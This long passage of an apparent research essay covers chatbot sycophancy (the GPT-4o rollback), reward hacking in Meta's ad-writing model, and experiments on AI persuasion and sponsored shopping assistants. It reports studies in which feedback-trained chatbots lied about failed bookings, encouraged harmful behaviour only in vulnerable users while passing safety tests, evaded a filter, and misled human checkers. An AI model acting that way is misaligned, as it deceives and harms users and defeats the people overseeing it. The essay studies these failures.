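A small shift in the weights can be enough. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w, the totals are

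honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

Training favours the flattering answer once the weight w exceeds one third. Raising w from 30% to 35% is therefore enough to switch training from favouring the honest answer to favouring the flattering one, even though nobody has asked for flattery.

### Good numbers and a bad feeling

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update.

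The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of training. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A version better at winning approval would do well in the test whether or not it gave better advice. The testers' impressions were more independent, and the testers did notice something, but OpenAI treated their impressions as weaker evidence than the metrics.

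The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had recognized the problem from early usage and user feedback. Late that night it reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

In this case people noticed the flattery faster than the company iterated. The first fix came three days after the release began, while OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The size of the audience probably helped. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one user in a hundred objected to the flattery, a test with 10,000 users would include 100 who objected, and the favourable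 average would hide their ratings. The full audience would include five million, who could compare conversations and complain in public.

Some people who noticed the sycophancy didn't mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions among ChatGPT users and found serious concern in about 9% of them and a loss of trust in about 1%. Some users lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. Others welcomed the support and compared it to established techniques in psychotherapy.

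### Would users have caught a subtler change?

The April version was easy to recognise partly because it was extreme. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots that were either strongly or weakly sycophantic, and the average ratings differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. The ratings also suggest that people might miss uncritical agreement, which had almost no correlation with trust in two studies (−0.01 and 0.02). People did trust a chatbot less when it seemed more obsequious (−0.26 and −0.34). A company that trained away whatever lowered users' trust might therefore remove the obsequiousness and keep the uncritical agreement, just as penalising complaints can leave a mild dark pattern in place.

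Milder sycophancy was common before April 2025. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Their 2025 preprint adds that the version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that caused the outcry. It also reports that participants described a sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as other participants described a critical one that way.

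A/B tests might miss a series of small changes, because each test compares a new version only with the one before it. If five updates each made a model slightly more agreeable, every comparison could look harmless while the total change was large. Comparing all versions with a fixed standard would reveal this, and outsiders can do it too. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. That is good evidence against a gradual increase across the industry, at least in first replies to people asking for advice. It can't rule out a change that appears only in long conversations or only with certain users.

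### Clicks as a reward for writing advertisements

People who press a thumbs-up button know they are giving feedback, but Facebook users may not realize they also give it when they click on an advertisement or scroll past. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used past clicks to train a language model called AdLlama. The model is used in a tool that rewrites advertisers' text and suggests variations, and the advertisers choose which ones to run.

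They started with advertisements for which people had written several texts while keeping the picture, title and audience the same. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click rate counted as the winner. A reward model learned from about 7 million pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as the marketing system described earlier. AdLlama then wrote texts of its own, and training adjusted it to raise the average of

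r − β × KL − α × length

where r is the reward model's score and KL measures how far AdLlama's writing has moved from that of the model it started as. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties. The length penalty counteracts a tendency to write ever longer texts, and the KL penalty discourages strange ones that happen to score well.

The reward model picked the better of two unseen texts only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training against it for too long produced irrelevant or repetitive text that still scored well, which researchers call reward hacking. Jiang and Nikulkov's team decided when to stop training by checking the texts with a second reward model, trained on different data, and with a small number of human judgements.

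Even this weak signal produced a gain with real users. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Together, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, probably because they liked its suggestions better.

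This is a big step for one round of training on a mature platform. But the figure is a ten-week average, so it doesn't show whether the effect faded as people got used to the new style. It also counts clicks rather than purchases, which Meta's researchers considered too rare to give a clear signal.

AdLlama's training used only old data, so nobody on Facebook saw the texts it tried during training. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's advertisements back into later training. That would turn a single round of training into a continuing search, which could find styles no human advertiser had tried.

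### Targeting the few people who reward harmful advice

Everyone who used GPT-4o at the end of April 2025 had the same version, so they could compare their experiences. A model can also learn to behave differently with different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then used the updated chatbot to produce the next batch.

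In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see what the software had done and gave bad ratings when they heard about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds it was doing so, although it had started from a model with safety training.

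The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a few rewarded encouragement. Background notes on those few implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so the chatbot could use other cues.

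The chatbot learned to target vulnerable people without anyone designing the training to do so, because a model that can tell two groups apart earns the most reward by giving each group what that group rewards, however small one of them is. Even if every reply to the 2% became harmful, the overall share of harmful replies would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. The other 98% of users wouldn't see the harmful replies, so they couldn't raise the alarm as ChatGPT's users did.

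Williams and Carroll's team deliberately chose situations in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments show that training can produce a targeted strategy when targeting earns good ratings, but not how often it would earn them from real people. OpenAI's update, which used thumbs ratings from real users, later provided part of the missing evidence. Those ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, but OpenAI's accounts describe a general change in behaviour and don't indicate that the model singled out particular users.

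### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and asked people to look for mistakes in the models' work. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

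| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In a pilot study for the programming task, human checkers had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, wrong programs often passed all the new tests that people wrote for them. The code was also harder to read, which made people rely more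 on their tests.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

These evaluators knew that mistakes were likely and had a financial reason to find them, so ordinary users would probably do worse. But the models were small and often got the tasks wrong, and the time limits were short. Someone with an hour might catch most of the errors.

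A much newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, has a related weakness. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly dispute the model's answers to factual questions. The model was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, and 81.9% of the time when its instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement. It could therefore have given many more correct answers than it did without those instructions, although the experiment doesn't show which part of its training made it give in to the user.

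### How much flattery people want

Training on approval produces flattery only if people reward flattery. In the most realistic experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version was instructed to treat their actions as justified, the other as unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

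That comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that told people they were wrong. In another of the experiments, participants read the same reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. They trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but this scepticism did not reduce its effect on their judgement of the conflict.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. In a separate study, participants talked to one version every other day for three weeks. They felt slightly more understood as the weeks went on,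 and the rise was steeper with the flattering version, which is the opposite of habituation. By the end, users of the flattering version were a little less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

Making a chatbot more flattering than usual doesn't seem to increase users' approval. Conlon and Schwardmann gave some of their 1,500 participants an ordinary chatbot and others a more sycophantic version. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between ordinary GPT-5.4-mini and two versions told to be more agreeable. But people rated a version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others.

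These results are consistent if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then levels off or falls, and if ordinary chatbots are already near that point, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Training on approval would then push a model towards the level of flattery that people like best and keep it there. GPT-4o's April version presumably went past that level. A model that stayed there would probably draw few complaints, even if its agreement was distorting people's judgement.

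### Approval also rewards real help

People also give good ratings to answers that solve their problem, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A model trained on approval can therefore be both flattering and useful. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the net effect on people's choices. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either after talking to a chatbot or without one.

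The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chatbot did. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version lost much of the benefit but didn't leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot did.

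Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people discount the flattery they expect. Suppose a chatbot rates business plans out of ten and always adds two points. A user who knows this subtracts two and gets an honest rating. If an update raises the bonus to three points and she still subtracts two, she overrates her plan by one point until she learns the new level. Her error is

b − b̂

where b is the real slant and b̂ is the slant she expects. A constant slant does little harm once she has learned it, but a slant that grows faster than she learns will keep misleading her. This is the mismatch claim again, and it makes the stability of a chatbot's behaviour as important as its average level of flattery.

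People who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the chatbot, which fits this explanation, though frequent users may differ in other ways. Discounting also can't help if a chatbot gives every plan ten out of ten, because the rating then contains no information.

### Remedies and what they cost

OpenAI undid the April change by restoring the old version of GPT-4o. For future updates, it promised to test for sycophancy, to block a release over doubts about a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good, and to add an opt-in trial phase. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could work if flattery, like clickbait, loses its appeal. But participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study still felt more understood by the flattering chatbot after three weeks,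 so a company might have to wait much longer than that or ask about something other than satisfaction.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by adding examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful replies, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

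They also used a second language model to look for harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler tactic. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and tried to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter had removed the behaviour it could detect, but the reward still favoured anything that kept users from finding out about the error.

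Simply instructing a model to put accuracy first worked better in Naveed and Fain's experiments, but users liked the result less. Some participants discussed policy questions with the chatbot, and others used it to improve emails they had written. The accurate and ordinary versions changed people's opinions about equally often, and the final emails were about equally good. A company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would therefore keep the ordinary one and give up 22 percentage points of accuracy under pressure, and its users would have little reason to suspect the loss.

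## What speed adds when AI competes with expert persuaders

Training and A/B tests let a system learn from many people at once. Within a single conversation, a chatbot has to wait for each reply as a human persuader does, but it can write much faster. Throughput is the amount of text or the number of claims a persuader delivers in a given time. It differs from iteration speed, since a persuader who never adjusts to the listener can still overwhelm her with arguments.

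Experiments up to early 2025 gave little sign that AI's speed matters. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between language models and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But four of the seven studies compared single written messages, where writing faster gives the AI no advantage because a human author can take as long as she likes.

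*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much better human persuaders in live text conversations. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. Software paired participants at random with an AI or a human, and nobody told them which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns.

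The weakest opponents were 132 ordinary members of the public. Another 87 people were the top performers in an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue about, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

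| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people, which is less than the AI's lead over the debaters. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately across the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average. The AI's lead was smaller among participants who already knew a lot about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew little (7.0 points).

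The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that choices about fractions of a pound may not generalise well to real donation decisions. The canvassers also had to type, which is probably not how most of them learned to raise money.

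### Eight hours with the AI that had won

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to learn from their defeat in two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the listener's opinion. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written instead.

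They seem to have drawn the right lesson. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made about 1.6 more checkable factual claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Yet their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain could be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

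Eight hours isn't long, and it leaves room for a useful improvement. But the debaters had help that ordinary people never get, including a measured result for every conversation. With about 1,000 conversations, the researchers could estimate the debaters' average effect to within about 1.5 points, but a single debater had only about 20 conversations to study. By the same arithmetic, that leaves a margin of roughly 10 points, far too wide to show which of two techniques works better. The pooling asymmetry therefore affects human persuaders as well as their audiences.

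This is evidence about how fast experts learn to persuade, and only indirectly about how fast listeners learn to resist. Nobody coached the listeners.

### Holding the AI to human length and pace

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and Wagner's team added a version of the AI to the second experiment that was constrained to reply at about a debater's length and speed.

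The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day to

(E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations and the goal is 54, the formula asks for 48 words in the second half. The constrained AI ended up with 55 words per reply and a delay of 92 seconds.

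The ordinary AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the constrained AI tied with them (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). In a direct comparison, the ordinary AI beat the constrained version by 4.2 points.

The experiment can't separate the effects of length and pace, because the researchers limited both together. Separating them would take two more versions, one with short, instant replies and one with long, slow ones. Length probably had the larger effect. The two sides took strict turns and stopped after ten at most, so replying quickly didn't give the AI an extra turn. Six replies of 294 words come to 1,764 words however long each takes to arrive, while six replies of 55 words come to 330. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs over a minute to read one of the AI's long replies, so much of its writing speed is wasted. But a delay of a minute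 and a half gives the reader time to get bored or to think of an objection.

Participants also rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, a third change that may have contributed to its lost ground by making people more willing to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, apparently because they didn't expect to change its mind. Arguing back makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe. When participants were told that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank.

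The rules of the chat also held the human persuaders back. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed the ban on pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. But a real campaigner with a file of good paragraphs could send 300 words in a few seconds, which might shrink the AI's lead without any limit on the AI.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

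Hackenburg and colleagues think higher throughput makes persuaders more effective by letting them make more factual claims. They used software to extract every checkable claim from the conversations and search the web for evidence. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The figure was about the same among humans alone and among AI systems alone. In a separate analysis of individual conversations, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans after adjusting for the number of claims.

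Participants' ratings fit this account. When the researchers constrained the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the partner understood them fell by about half as much. In most human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, so reciting facts instead of telling stories does not explain why human persuaders did worse than the AI.

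But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims on its own, and one comparison fits the theory badly. If a rise of 1.6 claims is a 54% increase, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The constrained AI made about 12 in messages of nearly the same length, yet it only tied with them. The debaters must have made up the difference somehow, perhaps by choosing better arguments.

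It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each one might make the case slightly more convincing. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two explanations, people are responding to reasons. The third is a mental shortcut that a persuader can exploit with a long list of weak points.

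The listeners were bad at telling when a claim was false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, which means one measure accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the other. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

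The AI's speed makes checking its claims impractical. It made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. If it takes two minutes to look up a claim, checking all of them takes an hour and a quarter, about five times as long as the conversation. This mismatch between machine speed and human noticing comes from the AI making claims faster than the listener can check them, not from iteration.

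### Training a model to persuade

The AI systems in these experiments were commercial models following a written prompt taken from earlier research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured which methods make a model more persuasive. According to Simon, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed several hundred political issues with 19 models. Opinions moved by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41 to 52% more effective than single written messages, depending on the model.

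Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by as much as 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual did less. The most effective kind of training used a reward model trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot searched for a persuasive reply by writing several, using the reward model as a simulated listener, and sending the one with the highest predicted effect.

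The model did best when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that this instruction beat prompts based on decades of psychological research, such as moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

The training and prompting that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. One plausible reason is that a model trained or prompted to supply more facts runs out of true ones that support its case. Listeners in the later experiments barely noticed inaccuracy, so a company that trained a model only to change opinions would get little warning from its audience that accuracy was falling.

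### What remained after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and Wagner's team recontacted all participants, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions rated the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversation (typically ten).

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

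The AI's remaining effect was statistically significant and 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders', which was not significant. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

This is a large loss, but some of the effect lasted for months, so people probably hadn't just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The results also count against the idea that the AI overwhelmed people, because opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade faster, and the share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for the AI as for the humans.

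People may have forgotten the arguments or heard opposing ones, so the decline doesn't mean that they had learned to resist, and neither would protect them in the next conversation. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each month over ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months. By the formula for replacing a stimulus, someone who could repeat the conversation every month at full strength would keep about 91% of the initial effect on average. But nobody has shown that a fifth conversation on the same subject works as well as the first.

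### Is it manipulation if the AI gives reasons?

In these experiments, the AI mostly supplied arguments that people could inspect, which Simon would call persuasion, not manipulation. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, goes further and argues that most persuasion works this way, because the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in her interests and show her the evidence. A very capable AI could be extraordinarily persuasive by doing only that. If so, people in the experiments may have changed their minds for good reasons, and would have had no need to notice or resist the AI's influence.

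The objection is right about true and relevant claims, since a listener who learns 37 of them is better informed than one who learns three. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

But the method also works for false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against it, and came away trusting AI more.

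The truth had some advantages. Arguing against the theory produced more very large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These results suggest that protection depends more on whoever writes the AI's instructions than on the person reading its replies.

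Being able to inspect a persuader's reasons protects people only if they have time to do it. A listener can question a doubtful statistic in a slow exchange, but when statistics come quickly she has to take most of them on trust, even if each would be easy to check. The same kind of argument can therefore move from persuasion towards manipulation as it speeds up, particularly if the persuader knows that some of the claims are false and relies on nobody having time to find out.

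### Why the effects are hard to find outside paid studies

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, examined the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none of the influence that might be expected if AI can out-argue world champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. Polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, so there was no late swing towards the side with more AI messaging. Five foreign influence operations that OpenAI described in its first report on the subject had also failed to reach real audiences.

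The election results are weak evidence about conversations, because advertisements made with AI are not conversations and many other things move voters. A campaign that used chatbots to text voters is more informative. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people targeted. If each of them moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion among the targeted voters would shift by about 0.04 points, which no poll could detect. The chatbots may have been as persuasive as the experiments suggest and still have had no visible effect.

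Simon makes the same point about attention. Participants in an experiment have agreed to listen and are paid for it. A campaign has to spend money to find willing listeners, so using AI saves it too little to transform politics. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with outreach included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional methods.

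People already spend hours with chatbots by choice, so a company might be able to influence them without having to find them first. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people, who used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Some of the others used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

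The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden version had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks to create more openings. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users who received the hidden arguments moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after the open conversation. Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the open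 conversation's effect immediately, while the effects of many hidden arguments had had weeks to fade.

High throughput makes persuasion harder to hide. The long, fact-filled replies that made AI persuasive elsewhere would look very odd in a conversation about holiday plans. Users who had the open conversation were much more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations), while those who got the hidden arguments were only slightly more likely to think so (by 0.13). The open conversation still changed far more minds, which suggests that people can be swayed even when they notice the pressure, as they can be by aggressive dark patterns.

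Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions mild and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might build a more persuasive one. They also point out that even a very small effect could decide a close election.

Some evidence suggests that AI can persuade people who never signed up for a study. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly let AI accounts post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts were more successful than about 98% of the human users. The result held after the researchers accounted for how soon each comment appeared, so replying quickly doesn't explain it. But some of the accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, which is manipulation. The accounts also didn't have to win people's attention, since everyone who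 posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader.

Campaign chatbots may improve as they collect more conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day and record what voters care about. At that rate, a chatbot can match the 10,000 conversations a canvasser has in a career within days. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), campaigns also use this information to shape later messages, so the whole operation adapts its persuasion to what voters say.

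The speed of a texting campaign depends on how many voters answer. At a response rate of 1.7%, a campaign has to text about 59,000 people to get 1,000 conversations, then find out whether those people changed their minds. A shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor has neither problem, because customers start the conversations and their purchases show what worked.

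## How often users notice that a chatbot is steering them

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a sponsored shopping assistant can steer people and how many of them notice.

In one study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

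| Version | What shoppers knew about sponsorship | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that lists sponsored books first | Nothing | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists them first but describes all books neutrally | Nothing | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | Nothing | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with disclosure | A warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
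| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | Nothing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chat, but about 34 more of every 100 shoppers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them than when it was neutral. The five models did not differ significantly.

The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, but the best predictors of a shopper choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. If they did, a shopper on guard against a hard sell would be watching for the wrong thing, because a flat description doesn't look like selling. She also can't know how the chatbot would have described the same book if it had no sponsored books to promote.

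### What the detection score counts

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of shoppers reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books those shoppers named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%, which is low because most people noticed nothing. Those who did notice usually knew what the chatbot was promoting, although someone who named one sponsored book and missed four others would still get 100% on the second measure.

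The survey came after the choice, so it can't show whether people noticed the bias in time to resist it. Even if everyone who reported bias had picked a sponsored book, another 39% of shoppers (61.2 minus 22.3) picked one without reporting bias, though some of them would have done so without being steered.

Asking about bias can also make people suspicious. For the neutral chatbot, the score was 3.6% and the accuracy of those who reported bias was 37.6%, so about 10% of shoppers reported it. Some may have noticed the order of the books, but many were probably guessing. If 10% would report bias in any chatbot, persuasion alerted only about another 13% of shoppers, and hidden persuasion, which 14.6% reported, about another 5%.

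By the same rough arithmetic, a sponsor gains little by hiding the persuasion. Hiding it cut the extra shoppers who chose a sponsored book from 34 per hundred to 14 and the extra shoppers who noticed the steering from 13 to 5, a drop of about 60% in both. A sponsor could get much the same result by using the more obvious chatbot in 40% of conversations and the neutral one in the rest.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

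In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided prompting suspicion by not asking about hidden motives. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

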